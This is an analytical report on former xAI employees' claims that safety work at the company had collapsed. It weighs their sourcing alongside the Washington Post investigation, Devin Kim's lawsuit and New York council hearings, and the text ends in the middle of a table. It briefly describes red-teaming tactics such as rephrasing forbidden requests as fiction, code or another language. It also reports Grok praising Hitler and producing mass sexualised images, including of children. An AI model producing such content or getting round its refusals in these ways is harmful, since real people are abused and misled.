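# Former xAI employees' claims to The Verge that safety was a "dead org"

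## xAI, Grok and the departures of February 2026

Hayden Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published by the technology news site The Verge on 13 February 2026, quoted two anonymous former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. They said that its safety team was gone and that xAI released changes to its chatbot, Grok, with little review. One called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and the other said that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

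The article appeared eleven days after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. Senior staff were leaving xAI that week, and Musk was restructuring it. These circumstances affect how much weight the two accounts deserve.

### The company and its chatbot

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, who had previously worked at companies including Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Reports of twelve co-founders include Musk. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and by February 2026 it had more than 1,000 employees.

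Grok is both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. The distinction matters for any argument about review because a company can change the chatbot without changing the model. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but editing the system prompt, the standing instructions supplied to the chatbot before every conversation, may take a few minutes and can alter how Grok answers everyone.

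Grok has its own website and app, with paid tiers that allow heavier use. It is also built into X, formerly Twitter, where users can call on it in a public thread and it replies publicly. Outside developers can build the models into their own software, and xAI sells versions to businesses and government bodies. A companion system, Imagine, makes pictures and videos.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus that Musk's rocket company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features in the 30 days to 31 March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users. These are the company's own estimates, and they count only people with registered accounts.

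Grok's link with X means that a bad answer can do more harm. Only one person sees a bad answer that a chatbot gives in a private window, but an answer Grok gives on X is already on a social network. The same owner controls both Grok and the network that spreads its answers.

### Three companies, one owner

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. xAI took over X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX describes both purchases as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both companies in each deal. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the second deal as saying that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

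xAI needed the money. SpaceX's AI business, which consists of xAI and X, took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt, well-funded rivals and regulators looking into the sexualised images that its chatbot had spread. SpaceX, meanwhile, was preparing to list on the stock market within months. So in February 2026 xAI was under pressure to catch up quickly, and its new parent had reasons to want no fresh scandal. Those two pressures pull in opposite directions on safety work, and the finances alone do not show which one won.

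### Who left, and when

TechCrunch, another technology news site, kept a dated list of the people who announced on X that they had left. It begins on 6 February with an engineer, Ayush Jaiswal. Shayan Salehian, who had worked on Grok's behaviour in the later stages of training, followed the next day. On 9 February Simon Zhai, a member of the technical staff, posted a farewell, and so did Tony Wu, the co-founder who led the team working on reasoning. (Some outlets date Wu's post to 10 February.)

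Jimmy Ba, another co-founder, announced his last day on 10 February. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Ba had led both research and safety, so his exit bears more directly on The Verge's story than the others do. Four more people announced they were leaving that day, including Hang Gao, who had worked on Imagine, and Chace Lee, from the founding team of the software project Macrohard. One more person announced a departure on each of the next two days.

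After Wu and Ba left, six of the twelve founders remained, including Musk. Kyle Kosic had moved to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin had left during 2025, and Greg Yang had stepped back in January 2026 because of ill health.

The number of departures is easy to overstate. TechCrunch's list has eleven names, including the co-founders Wu and Ba. A later TechCrunch item, *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*, reported that eleven engineers and two co-founders had left, which the list does not support. Not all eleven left in February. Vahid Kazemi, a machine-learning specialist, had left a few weeks earlier, and Roland Gavrilescu had left in November to found a start-up. The eleven made up about one per cent of the staff, and their exits made news because a few of them were senior.

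Musk presented a new structure to the whole staff on 10 or 11 February (reports differ) and then posted the recording. The structure had four areas: Grok Main and Voice, for the main model and its spoken version; Coding, for programming tools; Imagine, for pictures and video; and Macrohard, a plan for AI agents that can do the computer work of an entire company. The chart he shared showed no safety team.

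### Why they left

Musk wrote on X that xAI had reorganised "to improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff at the meeting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also told them that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. TechCrunch took the X post to mean that the exits were not voluntary. That reading goes too far for at least Wu, who wrote that he had resigned, and Musk referred only to "some people" without saying who they were.

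The people leaving mostly talked about what they would do next. Wu wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". Kazemi thought all AI laboratories were building the same thing and found it boring. Three of those on the list said they were starting something with other former xAI engineers.

The merger may have made it financially easier to leave. xAI's shareholders reportedly received $250 billion in new shares, and Field pointed out that employees with a stake would now be better able to fund their own ideas. Employees also often leave around the time of a merger. The Next Web linked Ba's resignation to internal tension over demands for better model performance, and Nolan mentioned disputes about the pace of product development.

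The Verge's first source said that many colleagues were unhappy with the company's disregard for safety and with its turn towards NSFW ("not safe for work", here mostly sexual) content. None of the eleven public farewells gives disillusionment over safety as a reason for leaving, but this is weak evidence that it played no part. People who sign a farewell with their own name, and who may hold shares in a company about to go public, have good reason to be gracious, and The Verge's first source asked for anonymity out of fear of retaliation. Still, the departures do not by themselves support the claim about safety, because people had enough other reasons to leave.

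By 28 March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left xAI. By then Musk had also conceded that the company was "not built right" and said he was rebuilding it. The Information later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, by choice or otherwise. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI (Xinhua, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). SpaceX went public in June.

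### What a safety team does

A safety team's main job is to find, reduce and monitor the harm a model can do. The easiest way to understand this work is to follow one new model from development to public release.

Safety work starts with testing what harm people could do with the model. Staff ask it questions whose answers would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice computer network, and compare the results with what a person could manage without it. They also try to get around the model's refusals by rephrasing a forbidden request as fiction, as computer code or in another language until one version works. This is called red-teaming. The results indicate how much protection the model needs, and many developers publish a summary in a model card, a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards.

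Next, the team trains the model to refuse certain requests. It assembles a large set of requests, each paired with the reply it wants, and uses them in further training to make those replies more likely. The set has to include harmless requests that sound alarming, because a model that has only learned to refuse will also refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses. Somebody must therefore decide which requests the model should refuse and write down the rule, which is as much a policy question as an engineering one.

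Training can't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests, so the team also builds filters around it. One program checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the output before the user sees it. For pictures, a common filter compares each file with a database of digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This works well for old images in circulation but can't catch one that an AI system has just generated, because no database contains it yet. To prevent new images from getting through, the company needs a classifier, which is a second model that judges what a picture shows, or a limit on the feature itself, such as a block on undressing people in uploaded photographs. Someone who says that a company has "basic filters" could mean any of these measures.

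Someone other than the author of the change then has to review the release against limits fixed in advance, with the power to reject it. Small changes need this review too, because one new line in a system prompt can reach every user at once.

After release, the team reads complaints and samples of the output, withdraws a feature or restores an earlier version when something goes wrong, and reports illegal material to the authorities. A careful team also adds each failure to its tests so that the next model is checked for it.

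Companies divide safety work in different ways. The researchers who train a model may also train it to refuse certain requests, a social network's moderators may handle complaints, and lawyers may deal with regulators. A company without a department called "safety" may therefore still do some of this work. But if engineers can release changes directly to the public, a safety team may learn about a change only when users do.

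### Three meanings of "safety"

Much of the quarrel over xAI comes from a word that people use for three different things.

One kind of safety work is preventing illegal or abusive content, especially CSAM and sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Such content has identifiable victims, and the law in many countries largely determines what a company may allow. The flood of AI-made sexual images on X around the turn of 2026 was a failure to prevent this kind of content.

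Another part of safety is preventing catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a large attack on computer networks. A company cannot wait for complaints to find out that these safeguards are weak, so the evidence has to come mostly from tests. An outsider who chats with Grok for an afternoon will learn little about how well the safeguards work.

The third is limiting offensive speech, such as slurs, insults and praise for extremists. Nolan recalled that xAI had to change Grok in the summer of 2025 after it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. People disagree about this kind of safety more than about the other two. Many people who want a chatbot to refuse to make CSAM or explain how to culture anthrax would call it censorship if it refused to tell a crude joke. This third meaning best fits the remark by The Verge's second source that safety means censorship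 to Musk, "in a sense".

A developer could in principle drop the limits on rudeness and keep all the others, so a chatbot's tone doesn't show whether its maker tests for weapons knowledge. In practice the limits are harder to separate, and SpaceX has acknowledged to investors that settings meant to loosen Grok's tone could also let through abuse. Its filing, as quoted in *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, describes Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes as built to give "less reserved or irreverent" output, and lists misinformation, explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among their risks.

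## What the two former employees told The Verge

Much of Field's article is about who was leaving xAI and what they planned to do next. Most of its material on safety comes in the second half, from two men who had worked there. Field quoted a handful of their remarks and paraphrased the rest. Several of the most serious claims, including that xAI had let its safety team go, appear only in paraphrase, so readers can't tell exactly how the men worded them.

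### The first source

The first source left xAI in the first six weeks of 2026. He said the company had let its safety team go, which was part of the reason Grok turned towards NSFW content. He also said that xAI was left with little or no safety review of its models, apart from basic filters for things like CSAM. His best-known remark is "Safety is a dead org at xAI", where "org" is office slang for a department.

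"Let go" normally means dismissed, which doesn't quite match what was already public. Field does not say how many people went, when, or who decided it. In January, Gold reported for CNN, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, that three people who had worked on xAI's small safety team had announced on X that they were leaving. They were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a safety team for the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. If the first source meant these three, "let go" may be the wrong phrase, although people who are pushed out often announce it as their own choice. If he meant other people, we can't tell from his account who they were.

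The claim that losing the team helped to cause the turn towards NSFW content is easier to test, because it depends on the order of events. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, for The Washington Post, that xAI was asking staff in spring 2025 to sign a waiver about working with sexual material. By summer it had dropped its advice that staff should skip such material when reviewing Grok's output. Three senior people responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures only in early December. Grok's turn towards sexual content was well under way months before they left, so their leaving cannot have started it. It may still have been a partial cause, if they would have slowed the change.

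The filters, the only safeguard the first source acknowledged, may have been weaker than his phrase suggests. One of Gold's sources questioned whether xAI was still using outside tools, such as those of the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the company Hive, to check for CSAM. Thorn told CNN that it no longer worked directly with X, which leaves open what xAI used for Grok. Hive did not reply.

The first source, who would have been in the chat himself, also said that xAI made many of its release decisions in a group chat on X that included Musk and the whole company. This at least made the decisions visible to anyone who might object, and staff could still have tested a feature before or after the discussion, but a chat does not replace a release review.

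### The second source

The second source said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and added that he meant both the image model and the chatbot. He spoke in the present tense, but he had left before the reorganisation of February 2026. Field doesn't say whether he left a few weeks before it or more than a year before, so it's unclear how current the claim was.

Taken literally, the second source's remark contradicts the first source, who said that some filters remained. The second source was probably speaking loosely, and the remark is more believable as a complaint that xAI did far too little. A single working safeguard would disprove the literal claim but would tell us almost nothing about whether the safeguards were adequate.

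His claim about releases is more useful. He said that engineers at xAI immediately "push to prod", meaning that they put changes straight into the public version, and that for a long time no human review was involved. Field's short paraphrase leaves out what the engineers were changing. The changes could have been a new button in the app, a line of the system prompt or a newly trained model, which carry very different risks. "Human review" could mean a colleague reading the code or a safety specialist testing the result, and automatic tests may have been running all along. The phrase "for a long time" suggests that xAI eventually introduced human review, though he gave no date.

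The second source said that Musk "actively is trying to make the model more unhinged", which an employee could have seen for himself in meetings or in messages to staff. He said this was "because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him". Here the source was inferring Musk's motive, and the words "in a sense" suggest that he knew it. He could be right about what Musk was doing but wrong about why, for example if Musk wanted a ruder Grok mainly to attract users.

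He also said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that is true, an open group chat loses most of its value, because the people who could see a bad decision coming would have kept quiet. A general remark like this is hard to check, but individual cases can support it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers one possible case, a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim.

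The table separates the claims by source and by how a reader could check them.

| Claim | Source | Seen or judged | Period | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many colleagues disliked the NSFW focus and the disregard for safety | First | His impression of other people's views | Up to early 2026 | Accounts from other staff, or internal messages |
| xAI let the safety team go | First | An event, though he may have heard of it second-hand | No date; before he left | Names, leaving dates and reasons; a staff list |
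| This was part of the reason for the NSFW turn | First | A judgement about cause | No date | The order of events; records of objections that the team raised |
| Little or no safety review remained beyond basic filters | First | A practice he may have seen, depending on his job | Around the time he left | Test results and sign-offs for particular releases |
| Safety was "a dead org" | First | A judgement | Around the time he left | Staff who then had safety as their main job and could block a release |
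| A company-wide chat with Musk in it settled many releases | First | A practice he could see | His time at xAI | The chat itself |
| "Zero safety" in the image model and the chatbot | Second | A sweeping judgement | Unclear; he left before February 2026 | Outside tests; a list of working safeguards |
| Musk wanted Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship | Second | Possibly an observation, joined to a judgement of motive | Unclear | Musk's instructions to staff and his public statements |
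| Engineers pushed changes straight to production, for a long time without human review | Second | A practice he could see | "A long time", with no dates | Logs showing who approved each change |
| People survived by "shutting up" | Second | A judgement about the workplace | His time at xAI | What happened to staff who objected |

xAI holds most of the records that would settle these claims, including the staff lists, approval logs and chat messages. Outsiders can test Grok's behaviour, and they can compare dates and public statements. They cannot easily find out who read a change before it went live.

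### Complaints that had nothing to do with safety

Both men were also disappointed in xAI as a business. The first source said it was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and that its staff worked fast but never produced a clear leap beyond what OpenAI, Anthropic or others had released. He felt that its leaders disagreed about which features to put first, and that infighting sometimes held up the work. The second source thought xAI could not beat OpenAI by doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier. He complained that there was "almost zero risky bet" and that the company would not try anything others had not already done.

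This complicates any judgment of their motives. Someone who thinks his old employer was badly run may describe everything about it, including safety, in the harshest terms. But neither man sounds like a campaigner who joined xAI to slow it down. The second source wanted the company to take more risks in its research, and a person with that complaint has no obvious reason to invent a lack of safeguards.

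In what Field published, neither man said he had left xAI because of safety. The first source said that many of his colleagues there were disillusioned. According to the notes to a podcast episode, The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, Field thinks that ideology and a sense of mission matter more than money when AI researchers change jobs, because they are already very well paid. That may well be true of AI researchers in general, but it could still be wrong about these two.

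Their financial interests are unknown too. They would have had a reason not to attack the company if they still held shares, but a reason to attack it if they had joined or were starting a rival.

### How far the sourcing can carry the claims

The news agency AP allows material from anonymous sources only if it is "information and not opinion or speculation", is vital to the story and is not available in any other way. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. AP also routinely wants more than one independent source, as specific a description of each as possible and, where relevant, an account of the source's motive. These rules are a sensible checklist for readers, although they don't bind The Verge.

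By that standard, the claims about the safety team, the group chat and the lack of human review are information. "Dead org" and "zero safety" are closer to opinion, and the explanation for Musk's behaviour is partly speculation. Later retellings relied most on the opinions, probably because they are short and memorable.

Field does not give either man's job, seniority or length of time at xAI, so the reader cannot tell what they were in a position to see. An engineer who built data centres would have known about the group chat but might have known nothing about how his colleagues tested a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, while someone who had worked on Grok's behaviour would have known a great deal. Withholding these details is reasonable, because so few people at xAI worked on safety that a job title might have identified the man.

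Field says the first source feared retaliation, but says only that the second source requested anonymity. This gap is harder to excuse because The Verge's *Ethics Statement* takes the code of the Society of Professional Journalists as its baseline. That code, as quoted in SPJ's *The Whistleblower Project*, tells reporters to reserve anonymity for people who may face danger, retribution or other harm, and to explain why they granted it. The second source may well have had the same fear as the first, and the omission is a small lapse that isn't evidence he was unreliable.

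Field also does not mention asking xAI for comment. A response, or a statement that none had come, would have shown whether xAI disputed any particular claim. Asking might have achieved nothing, since the company had ignored a detailed request from Siddiqui and colleagues shortly before, and Gold had received only the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Musk replied publicly within two days, and MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) takes its title from his answer.

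Both former employees said that xAI was trying to catch up with its rivals and that it neglected safety, but each specific claim that someone could check came from only one of them. The first said that the company had let the safety team go. The second said that Musk wanted Grok to be more unhinged and that engineers had released changes without human review.

The two men's agreement is stronger evidence if they formed their views independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unhappy former employee has a 90 per cent chance of calling safety "dead" if it really is, and a 30 per cent chance if the company has merely cut it back. One such remark triples the odds that safety is dead, and a second, independent remark raises them to nine times their starting value. If the two men had discussed it or read the same press coverage, the second remark would add much less.

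The 30 per cent may also be too low. Reporters tend to hear from people with grievances. Field's article invites current and former xAI employees to get in touch, and contented staff have less reason to do so. If the true figure for people who talk to reporters is 60 per cent, two remarks only a little more than double the odds, even if they are unconnected.

Field supported the two accounts by citing the Washington Post investigation, whose reporters had interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. That helps, but readers cannot count the Post's sources as additional to Field's two sources, because some of the Post's were anonymous and could have included one or both of them.

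The two men's agreement is also limited to the kinds of safety they discussed. The first source spoke of safety in connection with NSFW content and CSAM, and the second in connection with an unruly chatbot and censorship. Neither mentioned tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Taken literally, "zero safety" would mean there were no such tests either, but nothing in the article shows that either man knew about that work.

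### How the story changed in the retelling

Other sites soon summarised the article, and several made its claims stronger or broader. Some exaggerated the number of sources. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, published by the science and technology site Futurism, quoted the two men accurately but introduced them as "several former staffers". The website VibeCodeHQ went further, describing sources who had spoken to TechCrunch, The Verge and The Decoder and painted "a consistent picture".

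*xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*, from the AI news site The Decoder, only summarised The Verge. The Verge also has a podcast called Decoder, on which Field discussed the departures. If VibeCodeHQ confused the two, its account still traces back to Field. A reader who counted each outlet as a separate confirmation would be counting the same interviews more than once. VibeCodeHQ also reports that former employees complained that xAI took engineers off model development to work on "public stunts", but neither man says this in Field's article.

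The retellings also included reasons for other people's departures. The Decoder's headline links safety concerns to the exodus of founders, but Field does not describe either source as a founder, and neither explained why Wu or Ba had left. Tangermann contrasted Musk's talk of a reorganisation with "the reality" that the former staff had grown frustrated. Both could be true, since a company can push some people out while others leave in frustration. The phrase "burned out" in the headline is also Futurism's.

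Some later reports dropped qualifications from The Verge's account. The Decoder reported that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, omitting the second source's "in a sense". MEXC wrote that former employees had reported that Musk "dismantled the internal safety department", but Field's paraphrase says that the safety team was "let go" and does not name the person who decided it. Musk may have done so, but that is an inference. MEXC also misstates the number of original co-founders remaining at xAI as 12, twice the true number.

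The most important change concerns the sexualised images that Grok produced around the turn of 2026. Field's article does not discuss that episode or give a count of the images, and it mentions CSAM only as something the remaining filters were meant to catch. Immediately after summarising what the second source had said about Musk, The Decoder added that Grok had generated sexualised images of children, which a reader could easily take as part of the source's testimony. Tangermann also mentioned the images, but as background in the writer's own voice.

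The OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, treats the connection as causal. It begins with the former employees' criticism of weakened safety measures, then says, "This lax approach led Grok to generate over a million sexualized images". The summary is labelled as AI-written, and the page warns against treating it as the OECD's official view. The entry also cites the "internal concerns and resignations" as support for classifying the matter as an incident.

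The scale is plausible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. That estimate came from people who had studied the images, while the two former employees gave no figure. The first source connected the loss of the safety team with Grok's general turn towards NSFW content, and the second said that the image model had no safety. Whether missing staff or missing review led to so many images is a separate question, and the OECD entry contains no evidence on it beyond the criticism it summarises.

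## What other former employees have said

Other insiders complained about safety at xAI before and after Field's two sources did. Gold heard from some of them for CNN in January 2026, and The Washington Post published a much longer investigation in early February. In June, the engineer Devin Kim filed a lawsuit under his own name. Their accounts agree with those of Field's sources on some points and conflict on others, most sharply on whether Musk was the problem.

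### The Washington Post's investigation

Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for the Post, as well as several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some asked for anonymity because they feared professional retribution, and the article, like Field's, names none of the former employees.

It is better at showing how many people made each claim. Three people described xAI's original advice to skip sexual material, and two said that xAI had dropped that advice by summer 2025. The estimate that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of requests to undress someone came from only one person, who worked with the image generator.

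The reporters also obtained a copy of the waiver about sexual material, which two former employees confirmed receiving. They obtained and verified code from Grok's website containing the instructions for its companion characters. This evidence shows what xAI asked of its staff and what it told Grok to do, without relying on anyone's memory or mood, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed a release.

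The Post's sources described managers ignoring safety staff. Two said that safety staff at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said these staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. According to two people, xAI had its own AI safety team for most of 2025, but it had only two or three members. These claims are less dramatic than "zero safety whatsoever" and better supported.

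Neither Musk nor his companies answered the reporters' questions, so the Post's article gives only one side of the story. But xAI ignored other reporters too, so its silence isn't evidence that it had no answer.

### Could the same people have spoken to several reporters?

Going by the dates, Field and the Post could have shared some sources. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* noted that at least one of Field's sources had left before the February wave, so he would have been a former employee while the Post was reporting. The other left in the first six weeks of 2026, so the same would be true of him only if he left early in that period.

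There were also few possible sources, because very few people had worked on safety at xAI. Gold, the Post's three reporters and Field were all looking for sources within a few weeks of one another, so they very likely approached some of the same people.

An overlap in sources would weaken the general charge of neglect only somewhat. "More than half a dozen" former employees means at least seven, so at least five would remain even if both of Field's sources were among them. But the Post doesn't say how many worked at xAI and how many at X, and someone who moderated posts on X may have known little about how xAI prepared a model for release.

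The question hardly matters for Field's most specific claims, that engineers pushed changes straight to production and that releases were decided in a group chat, because the Post reports neither.

CNN's reporting adds less, apart from the three departures from the safety team. *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an account of those departures on the little-known website Intelligibberish, says that none of the three gave a reason and that Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on content. The latter would fit what Field's second source said about Musk, but a retelling like this deserves little weight on its own.

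### Devin Kim's account of his dismissal

Readers can check much more of Kim's case because it includes names and dates. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) on 9 June 2026 in the state court for Santa Clara County, California. The account below is his side of the story.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He had worked at Amazon and then at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. At Scale AI, he led a project that helped OpenAI train systems to detect harmful content. Before he accepted xAI's offer, he asked to speak to co-founder Guodong Zhang and safety adviser Dan Hendrycks about how the company handled risk.

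For most of his time at xAI, Kim built tools. Starfleet Academy collected training data and evaluated models, and Nebula let researchers inspect how a model behaved and compare results across tests. xAI promoted him in December 2024 to lead this work, and he then reported to Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who left in February 2026. Kim moved to the AI safety team full time only in July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler on X, so he spent about two months there. But he probably already knew a fair amount about what researchers tested their models for, because he had built the system they used.

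According to the complaint, Kim began objecting in December 2024, when he told Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few resources and too little support. A month later he warned that Grok could give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risk and more training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks were also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and in August Kim sent a written report on this to xAI's legal department. The complaint alleges that Ba dismissed such warnings, saying "AI safety is useless", and that he had told Kim in autumn 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway".

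On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on the project. Musk said he had asked Ba to name a single rubric, or set of marking criteria, that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings the following week.

On the Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and suggested that they part ways. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. Someone from human resources took Kim's laptop and escorted him out. That night Hendrycks told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back but received no reply.

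The dates make it plausible that the project had something to do with the dismissal, but they fit several motives. Ba may have wanted to silence a critic, as Kim claims. He may have resented a subordinate who was reporting directly to Musk, especially if he knew that Musk had just been disparaging him. Or he may have thought the project was poor. The complaint also alleges that xAI fired Kim partly to stop his shares from vesting and becoming his to keep. Kim had by then been complaining for nine months, to Ba among others, without losing his job, but he didn't have Musk's attention until September.

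Kim gave no hint of this in his public farewell. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) quotes his post from 3 October 2025, which opens "September was my last month at xAI!" and then praises the tools his team had built. People who have just lost a job often write this way, so the post may not count for much against him.

### The Grok Code 1 allegation

The complaint's most serious charge may be that Ba tried to get round European safety rules in or around August 2025, during the release of Grok Code 1, a programming model. It alleges that he did this by "misrepresenting aspects of the model in order to avoid legally required testing". It also alleges that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

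The complaint does not name the rules, but the date fits the EU's AI Act, which began to place duties on the makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The Act requires tests for large-scale risks only from the makers of the most capable models, so a developer could try to avoid the tests by making a model sound less capable than it was. It is unclear whether Ba did anything like that. The complaint does not specify which aspects he misdescribed, whether he misled a regulator or only his colleagues, what Musk did, or whether the tests then took place.

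Kim was on the safety team that August, so he could well have known about such a dispute, but it is unclear from the complaint whether he witnessed it or heard about it secondhand. The company's correspondence with European officials and its internal messages from that month would probably settle the matter. Until someone produces them, this remains one side's allegation, and the man it concerns has not given his version on record.

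If the account is true, it supports the view that a senior person at xAI treated safety testing as an obstacle. In it, Musk supports the tests, which conflicts with how Field's second source described him. It also suggests that release review was weak, because a bad decision would stand unless Musk happened to notice it, and he was running several other companies at the time.

### What the lawsuit can and cannot establish

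Kim is easier to hold to account than an anonymous source, but his complaint gives only his side. His lawyers signed it, and it includes no sworn statement from him. The law also generally protects people from defamation claims over allegations in court papers, so exaggerating there is less risky than in a newspaper.

However, the complaint names people whom lawyers could question under oath, including Hendrycks, Zhang, Musk, then-head of legal Lily Lim, and two colleagues, Keiran Paster and Alex Pan. A plaintiff who invented conversations would take a large risk by naming so many people who could deny them. The August report to the legal department matters most, because it would show that Kim put his concerns in writing before he had any reason to sue.

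Kim could win his entire case without proving that Grok was unsafe. His main claim relies on California's whistleblower protections, and he argues that he had "reasonable cause to believe" he was disclosing violations of the law. He could be wrong about the violations and still win if he had good grounds for his belief and xAI fired him for voicing it. Even if everything he said about Grok was accurate, he could lose if xAI had another reason to dismiss him.

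Kim has a financial interest in the case, since he wants compensation and punitive damages. He filed three days before SpaceX's shares were due to start trading, when bad publicity would hurt the company most. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, had named Kim as its president only a week earlier. He therefore has a professional interest in the subject too. Hendrycks co-founded the center, so he is a less independent witness to the dismissal. None of this shows that Kim made anything up, and his work at Scale AI suggests that he was concerned about safety before the dispute.

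xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to either Reuters or TechCrunch, and Bellan also asked Ba for comment. Reports from October 2026, four months after the filing, still presented Kim's claims as allegations and mentioned neither a court ruling nor a formal answer from the defendants.

### The New York hearing

The company had a chance to answer Kim in public that month. On 28 September 2026, the New York City Council subpoenaed Musk and SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, to testify about AI safety. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had never used this power before. Musk was allowed to send a representative, but nobody from the company came to the hearing on 5 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all sent people. *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (Bot Mutiny,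 2026), citing CNBC, reports that the company agreed to appear after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, reports that at that first hearing, people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at those firms too. One of them, the former Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon, complained of a start-up mindset in which companies move fast and fix things later. If former employees say such things about several AI companies, similar complaints from former xAI staff are weaker evidence that xAI was unusually careless. Claims about missing staff or missing review are more useful for comparing the companies than claims about culture.

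Kim and a company representative testified on 16 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports Kim's statement that only three of 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training in his time. This is close to the Post's figure for the safety team, but it independently confirms that figure only if Kim was not one of the Post's two sources for it.

Kim otherwise repeated the core of his lawsuit: his warnings about bombs and biological weapons, his boss's contempt for safety, and his dismissal just before he was due to present his concerns. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), an English version of an article in The Korea Daily, adds a claim that the company had pressed Kim to bypass safety features. The complaint does not allege this. Kim may have said more in person than his lawyers wrote in the complaint, or the translation may have made a milder statement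 stronger, so the claim needs checking against a transcript before anyone relies on it.

BKReader reports that the company's witness was under oath but doesn't say whether Kim's testimony was sworn.

That witness was Gabriela Castillo Madrid, SpaceXAI's senior manager of global government affairs. She testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. According to Kang, Menin later told reporters that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath.

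The answer is surprising, because Reuters, Bloomberg and TechCrunch had all covered the lawsuit in June, and a government affairs manager preparing for a hearing on AI safety might be expected to have heard of it. But that doesn't prove she committed perjury. She may have meant that she had no first-hand knowledge of how Kim lost his job, and a company that is being sued has good reason to send someone who can't discuss the case. Menin was hardly neutral either, having just introduced a bill to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay.

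The testimony is almost no help in judging Kim's claims. Castillo Madrid neither confirmed nor denied them, and she offered no other explanation for the dismissal. When asked about a sexualised image that Menin had made with Grok, she said her safety team could look into it. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, complained afterwards that AI companies had been unable to answer basic questions, including about whistleblower protection, according to The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026).

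### Ba or Musk?

The former employees differ in what they could see and in whom they hold responsible.

| Witness | Named | Left | Known vantage point | Known interest | Holds responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field's first source | No | First six weeks of 2026 | Job not given | Unknown | No individual |
| Field's second source | No | Before the February 2026 reorganisation | Job not given | Unknown | Musk |
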